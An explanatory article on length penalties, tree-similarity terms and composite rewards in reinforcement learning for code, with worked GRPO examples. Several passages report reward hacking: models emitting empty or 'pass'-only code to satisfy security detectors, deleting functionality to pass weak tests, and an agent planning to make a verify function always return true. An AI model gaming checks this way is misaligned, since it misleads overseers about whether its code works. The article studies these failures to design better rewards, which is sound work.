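# Length penalties and structural-similarity terms in reinforcement learning for code

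## How reinforcement learning scores generated code

When researchers train a language model to write programs by reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure turns the output into a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Most of the reward usually comes from running tests or from a tool that searches for defects. Researchers can add a length term, such as a length penalty, which raises or lowers the reward according to the program's length. They can also add a structural-similarity term, which raises the reward when the program resembles a reference program. The reference may be a known correct solution, the model's own output before training, or the code that the model has to edit.

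Code models first learn to imitate large amounts of human-written code by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. This training favours overlap with existing text, but overlap is a poor guide to whether a program works. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the overlap scores used in translation research. A program can match a correct one almost everywhere and still fail because of one wrong comparison. Passing a test is much closer to what people want, but pass or fail is not a smooth function of the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient training cannot optimise it directly. Reinforcement learning can, because it uses the test result as a score without having to differentiate it.

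### The training loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), describes the training loop. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. A coding prompt is typically a problem statement in ordinary language, sometimes with a function signature or sample inputs and outputs. The model then writes several programs, called rollouts, for each prompt. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward, and the algorithm compares the rewards and changes the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

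*DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes a run with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million scored outputs, too many for people to read. The model learns about the task in this loop through the reward, so a property of the program that doesn't change the reward doesn't lead the algorithm to favor one rollout over another.

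### Sources of the main reward

A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using a compiler and a fixed set of test cases to check answers to programming-contest problems. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends tests as the main basis of the reward wherever they are available and require few resources, because they measure behaviour directly. However, tests measure behaviour only on the inputs in the suite, and they don't detect problems that leave the tested outputs unchanged, such as duplicated code or a security vulnerability that no test tries to exploit.

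Test-based rewards also have practical problems. Someone has to write the tests, and in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) judged good test suites too expensive for their 24,000 synthetic prompts in five programming languages. Rewards are also sparse on hard problems, because almost every rollout fails. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used ten rollouts per prompt to train DiffuCoder, a model that writes a program by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, and the test reward stayed near zero throughout training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes the same sparsity on competition problems, where a missing print statement or an extra label in the output can make a program fail every test.

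Compilers and parsers give an answer on nearly any text. They establish that the text is a legal program, which is a good deal less than establishing that it does the task. One common arrangement grades the failures. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave +1 to a program that passes all its unit tests, −0.3 to one that runs but fails a test, −0.6 to one that crashes and −1 to one that does not compile. Where no tests existed, compiling earned +1 and not compiling −1. How little the bare syntax check teaches is visible in the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues. DiffuCoder solved 14.9% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, after training on tests alone, and 7.3% after training on syntax alone. (They counted a task as solved only if three separate samples all passed.)

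A static analyser examines code without running it. Pylint, a checker for Python, reports undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and style problems, and combines them into a score from 0 to 10. Bandit, also for Python, flags risky constructs such as `eval` or weak cryptography. These tools match patterns, so a tidy but incorrect program can score well. But when each was used as the only reward for DiffuCoder, Pylint's score gave better results than tests, with 67.1% against 53.9% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and 15.5% against 14.9% on LiveCodeBench. The training problems were hard, so the test reward was almost always zero, and a less accurate reward can work better in that situation if it gives feedback on more programs. The result did not carry over cleanly to a sister model, Dream-Coder, which reached 4.0% on LiveCodeBench with Pylint and 8.1% with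 a reward that only checked whether the output contained extractable code.

For security, static analysers have further gaps. Wu and colleagues note that each tool covers a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, that the better ones are too slow for thousands of rollouts per step, and that many need code that compiles in full, while training prompts are often for a single function. They instead trained a language model to detect vulnerabilities, using labelled examples of secure and insecure code. The model reasons about a program before classifying it. Averaged over four benchmarks, it had a precision of 59% and a recall of 81%, so roughly four in ten of its alarms were false and it missed about one in five vulnerable programs. This was the best overall balance among the detectors they compared, including GPT-4.1.

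The detector also checks each program for only one weakness category from a public catalogue, the one the prompt is meant to provoke. A rollout that avoids that weakness but introduces a different one could presumably receive the full reward. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had observed models exploiting them in large training runs. But DeepSeek could use exact checks instead, and most security prompts have none.

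### The composite reward

When a designer wants more than one of these things at once, the usual device is a weighted sum. With a main objective $C$, a length term $L$ and a similarity term $S$, the composite reward for a program $y$ written in answer to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = w_C\,C(x,y) + w_L\,L(y) + w_S\,S(y, y_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference program and the three weights are numbers that the designer chooses. $C$ may be a test result, a detector's verdict or a mixture. $L$ is often negative, a penalty, and some versions of it measure length relative to the reference. Setting a weight to zero removes the term. Shojaee and colleagues had no length term and two similarity terms, one for grammatical structure and one for the flow of data between variables. Wu and colleagues used all three parts, with a detector as $C$.

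The two groups added the extra terms for different reasons. Shojaee and colleagues found the compiler signal too sparse and wanted a term that could distinguish one failing program from another. Wu and colleagues had no tests, so they needed another way to keep programs functional while the detector rewarded security. A similarity term can serve either purpose because it gives a graded score without running the program, but it needs a reference program for comparison.

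A designer can add the auxiliary terms to the test score or gate them, counting them only for programs that pass the tests. Masud and colleagues favour gating because a sum lets a good auxiliary score make up for failed tests.

Most structural-similarity terms compare abstract syntax trees (ASTs), which represent a program's grammatical structure without its spacing and formatting. The Python function below on the left returns the larger of two numbers. Its tree is on the right, slightly abridged, with node names from the documentation of Python's *ast* module.

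```
def larger(a, b):          Module
    if a > b:              └─ FunctionDef "larger"
        return a              ├─ arguments: a, b
    return b                  ├─ If
                              │  ├─ Compare (Gt)
                              │  │  ├─ Name "a"
                              │  │  └─ Name "b"
                              │  └─ Return
                              │     └─ Name "a"
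                              └─ Return
                                 └─ Name "b"
```

Each node represents one construct. The function contains an `If` and a `Return`, and the `If` contains a comparison (`Gt`, for "greater than") and another `Return`. A program can compare two trees by counting the nodes, parent-child pairs or whole branches they share. The tree omits comments and blank lines, so adding ten blank lines to this function would more than triple its line count without changing its AST.

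### From rewards to an update

GRPO does not use the reward as it stands. It uses the advantage, which is how far a rollout's reward lies from the average of its group, in units of the group's spread. For a group of $G$ rollouts from the same prompt with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take four rollouts, one for each outcome on the graded scale above. Their mean reward is −0.225 and their standard deviation 0.750.

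| Rollout | Outcome | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes all tests | +1.0 | +1.225 | +1.63 |
| B | runs, fails a test | −0.3 | −0.075 | −0.10 |
| C | crashes | −0.6 | −0.375 | −0.50 |
| D | does not compile | −1.0 | −0.775 | −1.03 |

The update makes A more probable and D much less probable, and barely changes the probability of B. With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, all three failures would have had an advantage of −0.58, and the model would have learned nothing about which one came closest.

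A program's advantage depends on the other programs in its group. If B is grouped with three programs that do not compile, its advantage is +1.73, higher than the correct program's in the table, even though B is still incorrect. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point about prompts that all or none of the rollouts solve. In such a group, an auxiliary reward term that varies between rollouts would alone determine their ranking.

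In the usual form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a passing program contains a useless check, training reinforces the check's tokens along with the rest, unless other rollouts without the check score higher. GRPO also limits the size of each update. It computes the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

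Most recipes also keep the model near its starting point with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model and maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from that copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a single token as $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, that difference is about 1.39, and the penalty is 0.055 at the $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, or 0.0014 at the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the penalty is meant to limit drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of the reward and the forgetting of earlier skills. It differs from a similarity term in that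 it compares the probabilities of two models rather than two finished programs. It also doesn't rule out bad programs. *ARMOR* (2026) observes that a model can collapse onto a few shortcut outputs with little penalty if the frozen model already produced them sometimes.

### Where the reward and the aim part

A Pylint score is a proxy for sound code, a clean verdict from a vulnerability detector is a proxy for the absence of weaknesses, and a test suite is a proxy for correct behaviour on every input. A proxy may agree with the real aim fairly well on the programs a model writes before training, but training then shifts the model towards programs that score highly. If the vulnerable programs that a detector misses share a habit of style, they receive the same reward as secure programs and the habit becomes more frequent. A detector that missed one vulnerable program in five on a benchmark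 may therefore miss a much larger share by the end of the run.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without producing the intended result. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts reward hacks in coding into 54 kinds, including hard-coded answers, excessive comments and over-verbosity. The paper also tests whether language models can detect reward hacking in 517 synthetic coding sessions, of which 249 were clean. GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested in January 2026, reached a detection score of 63%, so reviewing rollouts with another model would have missed many hacks. Some hacks are simple, such as submitting an empty file when the main reward comes from a vulnerability detector, since an empty file has no vulnerabilities.

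## Degenerate and bloated programs, and why training produces them

Training produces some programs that do too little, such as an empty file, and others that do the task but contain unnecessary code. A length penalty discourages unnecessary code but also increases the incentive to produce an empty file. Deshpande and colleagues list both faults under degraded solution quality in their catalogue of reward hacks.

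The function `larger` from the previous section can go wrong in two ways. The version on the left does nothing, and the version on the right works but takes eleven lines instead of the original four.

```
def larger(a, b):        def larger(a, b):
    pass                     if a is None or b is None:
                                 return None
                             result = None
                             if a > b:
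                                 result = a
                             elif b > a:
                                 result = b
                             else:
                                 result = a
                             return result
```

The left-hand version compiles and contains no vulnerability. The right-hand version gives the same answer as the original for any two numbers, so it passes the same tests.

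### Programs that do too little

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear account of a model learning to write nothing. The paper describes a recipe for training a model to write secure Python and to refuse help with cyberattacks. In the first stage, the model imitated worked examples that went through the relevant security rules before answering. In the second, it trained with GRPO on a mixture of prompts. The reward came from tests on ordinary coding problems, and from CodeGuru, an Amazon static analyser with 131 documented Python checks, on prompts designed to draw out vulnerable code. A response got 1 if it passed every check applied to it and 0 otherwise.

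The group observed that, under this scheme, models learned that an answer without code is always "secure". This is unsurprising, because on a security prompt an answer without code always got a reward of 1, while an answer with code got 1 only if the analyser found nothing wrong, which happened with some probability $p$. Writing code could therefore never have the higher expected reward. Liu and colleagues changed the rule to reserve the full reward for responses containing secure code and give 0.8 to refusals without code. They kept a partial reward for refusals because the model needs to refuse malicious requests, and because they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code. Under the new rule, writing code has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds 0.8.

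GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the effect is less even than that threshold implies. The table gives the advantage of one answer without code in a group with three other sampled answers to the same prompt.

| The other three answers | Advantage if no code earns 1 | Advantage if no code earns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| three secure programs | 0 | −1.73 |
| two secure, one vulnerable | +0.58 | +0.24 |
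| one secure, two vulnerable | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| three vulnerable programs | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The discount has a strong effect where the model already writes secure code reliably. Where every attempt is vulnerable, it has no effect, because dividing by the group's spread cancels it. Training can therefore still teach the model to withhold code on the prompts where it errs most, which may be acceptable to a team that prefers refusals to vulnerable code. Other prompts in the mixture discourage withholding code, since an answer without code fails the tests on an ordinary coding problem, and a judge model marked refusals of basic security questions as failures. Liu and colleagues report that the finished model refused fewer harmless requests than before and kept its coding ability, so the fix seems to have worked overall.

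However, their rule checks that code is present, and `pass` counts as code. The left-hand function above would apparently qualify for the full reward on a security prompt without tests.

Empty programs can score well on measures of code quality as well as on security detectors. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, from July 2021 to October 2026. Language models did the screening and data extraction, and Kadam reviewed their decisions. In one of the studies, which introduced a training method called REAL, a model rewarded only for code quality wrote empty programs or nothing but comments. In another, effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a formula that marks programs down for length and complexity. A re-evaluation that Kadam cites found that static analysers had overstated the security of generated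 code by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work. Ordinary bugs probably account for many of these failures, so the figures don't measure how common degenerate programs are.

Deleting part of a program is subtler than leaving it empty, and researchers met the problem well before language models wrote code. Automatic repair systems such as GenProg searched for a change that would make a faulty program pass its tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Some removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security vulnerabilities. The group then built Kali, which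 can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems. Weak tests allow such deletions. If a test checks only that a certain input no longer crashes the program, a patch can pass it by removing the code that handles that input.

Security tools have a similar gap. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), another study that Kadam discusses, had language models revise programs over several rounds, without training them. Requiring the revisions to pass a static analyser raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser's rules flag dangerous code, but they did not detect when a revision removed defensive code.

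Trivial code is mainly a problem for rewards based on compilation, since a function containing only `pass` compiles. Tests rule out most such programs, but Kadam quotes a case from a large training run in which an agent planned to get round its tests by making a `verify` function always return true. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in 8-billion-parameter models trained to revise their programs after seeing test results. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The group switched to a stepped reward: 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none.

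According to Kadam, the reinforcement learning methods that avoided collapse combined the quality score with a correctness score. Kadam also combined them, training two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with GRPO on a reward for passing tests with no analyser warnings. Kadam compared the trained models with the originals, in both cases sampling four programs and keeping the best by the same rule. Maintainability warnings per thousand lines fell from 19.2 to 12.9 on one model and from 20.7 to 14.0 on the other. Success on programming contests held after the models' training data ended went from 29.1% to 28.1% and from 24.1% to 22.8%, both within the margin of error. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark that the models have probably seen, one model lost 5.7 points and the other gained 6.5. The reward did not make the models collapse into empty programs, though it could have caused losses of correctness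 too small to detect.

### Programs that do too much

Bloat is harder to measure because somebody has to decide which lines a program doesn't need. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure it in 15 models working as coding agents. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem and extends its own code at each later stage. It is given a description of the required behaviour but never sees the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add more programming languages, automatic fixes and matching by code structure, so an early shortcut can make the later stages harder.

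Orlanski and colleagues define verbosity as the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\,\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{cloned lines}\,|}{\text{lines of code}}$$

Flagged lines match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, and cloned lines repeat the structure of other lines in the program. A line that is both flagged and cloned counts once, so the score lies between 0 and 1. In one example from the search problem, the agent's code stores intermediate results in variables it uses only once, and checks twice for empty lists where a simpler loop would need no check.

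A second measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of the complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. Each function's weight is its number of independent paths times the square root of its line count. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten independent paths.

Across 2,869 agent checkpoints, verbosity averaged 0.44 and erosion 0.68. In 473 Python repositories on GitHub, the averages were 0.19 and 0.34, and only 18 exceeded the agents' average verbosity. As the agents extended their code, verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs, by 0.0144 per stage on average, compared with a median of 0.0022 between sampled commits in the human repositories.

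The models differ a good deal, and the table lists a selection of them. Its middle column gives the share of stages at which the program passed every test, including tests carried over from earlier stages.

| Model | Stages passed | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.43 |
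| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.48 |

OpenAI's later models were less verbose than its earlier ones, while later versions of Anthropic's Opus were slightly more verbose. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Kadam ran the benchmark on thirteen that were current in October 2026. Models with higher scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, had much less erosion (a correlation of −0.97). However, three of the thirteen were far weaker than the rest, and a gap like that can produce a strong correlation by itself.

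The comparison with human code needs some caution. Orlanski and colleagues based their 137 patterns partly on verbose code they had observed and on common complaints on social media, and they targeted agents' habits, so the measure may detect waste more readily in agents' code than in people's. The human repositories are also maintained projects, some of them very large, while the agents' programs were new. The growth within a run is firmer evidence because it compares an agent with itself. Nearly all of that growth came from copying, with structural duplication rising by 96% over a run and the density of flagged patterns by only 0.3%. On one problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and handled seven options by hand, repeating the same pair of branches for each.

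Generated programs are not always long. Kadam cites work which found that language models tend to write code that is shorter than the reference solutions, and more complicated. A likely reconciliation is that bloat builds up when a model extends a program repeatedly, and is less of a problem in one short function. (Over-editing, in which a model changes more of an existing program than a fix requires, is a separate fault.)

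Asking for better code helps only partly. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed specific verbose habits to avoid. GPT 5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.3 Codex's verbosity fell from 0.46 to 0.31, with no change in the stages passed. The plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the losses. Kadam tested a more general instruction that named the quality to aim for. With one attempt per task, all four models wrote solutions that were 9% to 14% longer and had more maintainability warnings.

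### Why the extra code survives training

Tests do not directly penalize surplus code, and results from SlopCodeBench suggest that the indirect penalty is small too. The share of cloned lines and the density of flagged patterns at one stage had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.04 and −0.05). Total program length had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.21), but longer programs also tend to belong to later and harder stages. Length correlated much more strongly with the cost of running the agent at the next stage (0.50), which a reward based on tests leaves out.

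Such a reward may even slightly favour extra code. For example, the hidden tests might include an empty list even when the specification rules one out. A check for empty lists earns the reward if one appears and otherwise doesn't affect it, so adding the check raises the expected reward. This advantage shrinks if the extra code can introduce errors. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, has long had a similar problem with program growth.

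This argument is based on the form of the reward, and there is little direct evidence for it. SlopCodeBench tested finished models, most of them commercial, whose training rewards are not public. Most training studies don't measure side effects either. Of the 124 that Kadam reviewed, only 15 measured any aspect of quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

Some bloat probably comes from missing information rather than from rewards, and a length term in training would not supply that information. In one study that Kadam describes, GPT-3.5 reused none of a project's existing functions and wrote redundant new ones when it could not retrieve code from the project. The agents in SlopCodeBench could read their earlier code, but each stage started without the conversation that had produced it.

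#### Reward models that favour length

A second proposed cause is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Kadam summarises, found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward, and they traced this effect to the reward models. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gains that RLHF usually brings.

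This matters for code when a learned model judges the program. Kadam cites research in which every judge model tested changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renamed variables or added comments. In other research, judge models preferred longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones. A readability reward from such a model could plausibly encourage comments and padding. That would not explain bloat in a model trained only on tests. Singhal and colleagues studied the length of whole responses, not of programs.

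Selecting for fewer analyser warnings, by contrast, tends to favour shorter programs, with an empty program as the extreme case. In Kadam's experiments, sampling four programs and keeping the one that passed the visible tests with the fewest warnings gave solutions 2% to 13% shorter than those from a single attempt.

#### The length bias in GRPO

Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the *PurpCode* team, identified a third possible cause inside GRPO itself. Kadam reports their finding that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The cause is an averaging step. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. If response $i$ has $|o_i|$ tokens and advantage $A_i$, each token receives a push of roughly

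$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

before the algorithm limits the size of the update. Take a group of four in which one response is correct, so that each failure has an advantage of −0.58. A failed response of 400 tokens gets a push of −0.00145 on each token. One of 4,000 tokens gets −0.000145, a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long failures less, token for token, than short ones. For correct responses the same division favours brevity, because the positive push is concentrated on fewer tokens. Length should grow most on hard prompts, where failures dominate. A trainer can remove the effect by dividing by a fixed number in place of each response's own length.

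How much this bias affects the program's length depends on what else the response contains. If the model outputs only code, $|o_i|$ is the length of the program and the bias acts on it directly. A reasoning model might write 6,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 200-token program. Doubling the program would lengthen the response by only 3% and weaken the push on each token by about as much. Extra reasoning would weaken the push just as well, and reasoning already makes up most of the response, so the bias does little to favor longer programs in particular.

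The findings about reward models and GRPO both concern the length of whole responses. Longer reasoning could still lead to longer programs, but Kadam found no study that directly measured whether verbose reasoning produces verbose code. Chen and colleagues report anecdotally that, in preliminary experiments, their models sometimes reasoned at length inside code comments and never finished the program.

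### Repeated text

The same models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly. This problem is smaller than bloat and easier to detect, since the copies are exact. Liu and colleagues count a response as repetitive if a string of at least 32 characters repeats eight times or more. In *PurpCode*, such a response failed the format check and received no reward.

Chen and colleagues adopted the rule with a penalty of −0.9, which also applies to other formatting errors. The penalty is severe enough that, leaving aside a small term for improving on earlier attempts, a response that breaks the rule but whose program passes every test scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while a well-formed response that passes half the tests scores at least 0.2. The same part of the reward punishes repetition but gives well-formed responses a small bonus for longer reasoning. The group also fine-tuned the models before collecting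 its training data and cut the maximum response to about 6,000 tokens, so any improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

The rule checks the whole response, including the reasoning, for identical text. It would probably miss the seven near-identical pairs of branches that Opus 4.7 wrote, since the option names differ and there are fewer than eight. It could also penalise a legitimate table with many identical rows.

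### Which terms could detect which failures

A length penalty lowers the reward for every extra line or token, and tree similarity compares abstract syntax trees. Each can catch some bad programs that the other misses, which is one reason to use both, as Wu and colleagues do in their security method, SecCoderX. The table assumes a short, correct reference program. If the reference is itself bloated, as the model's own earlier output may be, a similarity term will help preserve the bloat.

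| Failure | Reward it can satisfy | Length penalty | Length compared with reference | Tree similarity | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | vulnerability detector, static analyser | no, favours it | yes | yes | require code, run tests |
| Deleted functionality | vulnerability detector, weak tests | no, favours it | if the deletion is large | if the deletion is large | tests of the deleted behaviour |
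| Trivial code that compiles | compiler, vulnerability detector | no, favours it | yes, unless padded | yes | tests |
| Redundant checks, duplicated logic | tests | yes | yes | yes | clone detection, pattern rules |
| Unrequested features | tests | yes | yes | yes | review against the request |
| Excessive comments | tests, some judge models | if it counts comments | if it counts comments | no, the tree omits them | limit on comments |
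| Repeated text in the program | tests, if the program still runs | yes | yes | if the text is code | repetition rule |

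## Length terms and what each form punishes

A length term can penalize every line, penalize programs shorter than a minimum, allow a range of lengths around a reference, or compare a program's length with that of the other rollouts for its prompt. These forms differ most in how they treat an empty file. The per-line penalty is the oldest and comes from genetic programming.

### Parsimony pressure in genetic programming

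Genetic programming usually starts with a population of small random programs. It gives each a fitness score, typically from test cases, and builds the next generation by mutating and recombining the fitter ones. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that after some generations the average program began to grow rapidly, often without any gain in fitness. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes the field's definition of bloat: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Growth alone isn't bloat, since a small random program normally has to grow before it can solve anything.

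*Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule, Foster and Dickinson, 1996) compared two remedies for program growth. With neither remedy, programs grew indefinitely, mostly through code that had no function. Removing this code did not stop the growth, which then came mainly from functional code that never ran. Only penalising longer programs appeared to keep their size bounded. This is a good argument for penalising length itself, because a rule against one kind of waste doesn't stop programs from growing through another.

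The penalty became known as parsimony pressure. In its usual form, a program $x$ with fitness $f(x)$ and size $\ell(x)$ has the adjusted fitness

$$f'(x) = f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

If the constant $c$ is too small, the programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the population converges on tiny programs that do nothing useful. *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) found that the average results of many penalised runs were poor because failed populations outweighed others where the penalty worked well. An average over several reinforcement learning runs could hide the same split.

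A later refinement recalculates $c$ in every generation as $\text{Cov}(\ell, f)/\text{Var}(\ell)$. With this value the adjusted fitness has no correlation with size, so selection favours neither long nor short programs and the average size stays roughly constant. However, this can erase a correct program's advantage if it needs more code than the failures. If one program in four is correct and has 50 lines, while the three failures have 20 lines each, the formula gives $c = 1/30$ and all four programs have an adjusted fitness of −0.67.

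Two other methods don't require a constant. Lexicographic parsimony compares sizes only when two programs have equal fitness. Pareto parsimony treats size and fitness as equal objectives and keeps every program that no other program beats on both. The Pareto rule always keeps an empty program, since nothing is shorter. One useless program does little harm in a large population, but a language model trained on a single reward has no population of other programs to limit the harm.

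### A cost proportional to length

The same penalty carries over to a composite reward. Let $C$ be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and measure its length against a reference program:

$$R = C - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{\ell_{\text{ref}}}$$

If the reference has 20 lines and a correct program has 50, the ratio is 2.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the program scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is lower than the score of 0 for an empty program that fails every test.

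In general, write $\rho$ for the ratio $\ell/\ell_{\text{ref}}$. A correct program beats an empty one when $1 - \lambda\rho > 0$, which means

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The limit is 0.4 in the example. Protecting correct programs up to five times the reference length requires a weight below 0.2. If the tests give partial credit, the rival may be a short program that earns a score $c$ at a length ratio $\sigma$, and the condition becomes $\lambda < (1-c)/(\rho-\sigma)$ when the correct program is longer. For the 50-line program to earn more reward than a 10-line program that passes half the tests, the weight must be below 0.25.

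These limits compare finished programs, but during training the model's attempts succeed only some of the time. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p - \lambda\rho$, so writing code beats writing nothing only when $p > \lambda\rho$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a 20-line attempt has to succeed more than a fifth of the time and a 50-line attempt more than half the time. A weight that ranks every correct program above the empty one can therefore still train the model to write nothing on hard problems.

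GRPO makes this worse on prompts where every rollout fails. If four failed programs have 0, 20, 20 and 40 lines, their rewards differ only through the length term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that term's weight, $\lambda$. The empty program gets an advantage of +1.41 and the 40-line program gets −1.41, whether $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.0005.

Applying the penalty only to successful attempts removes the reward for short failures. It doesn't remove the threshold, because a correct program with $\lambda\rho > 1$ still scores below zero. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, combines this gate with a slower penalty. A successful run of $n$ tokens scores 1 up to a free allowance of $N$ tokens, and after that

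$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln\frac{n}{N}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a run 2.5 times the allowance scores 0.54, and the score reaches zero at about 7.4 times the allowance. *FrogNano* also discards groups whose runs all earned the same task reward, so runs are never ranked by length alone. The token count covers the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its code.

### Floors and permitted bands

A floor punishes only programs that are too short. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, used one when they trained Mistral 7B to turn Singapore's building regulations into Python code skeletons. A skeleton names the classes and functions that a compliance checker needs and leaves each function body as `pass`. The main reward, between 0 and 1, measured the overlap between the model's set of classes and functions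 and the reference's. Invalid Python cost 1 point, and the length term was

$$L = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if } \ell < 100 \text{ and } |\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}}| > 25 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with lengths in tokens. The tolerance of 25 tokens exempts short answers to regulations that need only a short skeleton.

Shi and colleagues also trained without the two penalties. After about 1,000 steps, the model collapsed into invalid syntax and outputs with a single function containing only `pass`. The overlap score may have encouraged this, because a model that guesses badly can score higher by writing fewer functions. If the reference has ten functions, one correct function scores 1/10, while a list of 20 functions with two correct ones scores 2/28, or about 0.07. But they removed both penalties together, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the protection came from the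 floor.

Under the exact rule, if the reference is 60 tokens long, a 90-token answer loses 3 points and a 100-token answer loses none. A 100-token answer also loses no points when the reference is 2,000 tokens long. The floor therefore penalizes trivial outputs but not a long program with most of its functionality deleted, and it does almost nothing to discourage bloat.

The size of the penalty also matters because GRPO compares rewards within a group. Suppose three skeletons score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding a trivial fourth output with a reward of −3 changes these to +0.64, +0.58 and +0.51. The model learns to avoid the trivial output but learns very little about which skeleton is best. This should matter less as trivial outputs become rare, and training did improve the skeletons. In a model first trained for ten passes over the supervised data, 2,000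 steps of GRPO reduced the average number of tree edits needed to reach the reference from 29.24 to 23.00. Across all six starting models, trained for four to 14 passes, the average number of classes and functions that were not in the reference fell from 21.6 to 18.6. No length term penalized these additions, but the overlap score did, because each extra function enlarges the set it divides by. Nobody tested whether finished programs built on these skeletons worked.

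A permitted band adds an upper limit:

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \le \ell/\ell_{\text{ref}} \le b \\ -\kappa & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SecCoderX uses a length band. A band catches both an empty program and a very bloated one, and it leaves the model free to vary the length in between. It also gives no reason to remove waste inside the band, and a program just past the edge loses as much as one far beyond it. Some methods instead charge for the distance from a target length, which removes the sudden edge but punishes every departure from the target. (In program repair, a trainer can penalise the size of the edit instead.)

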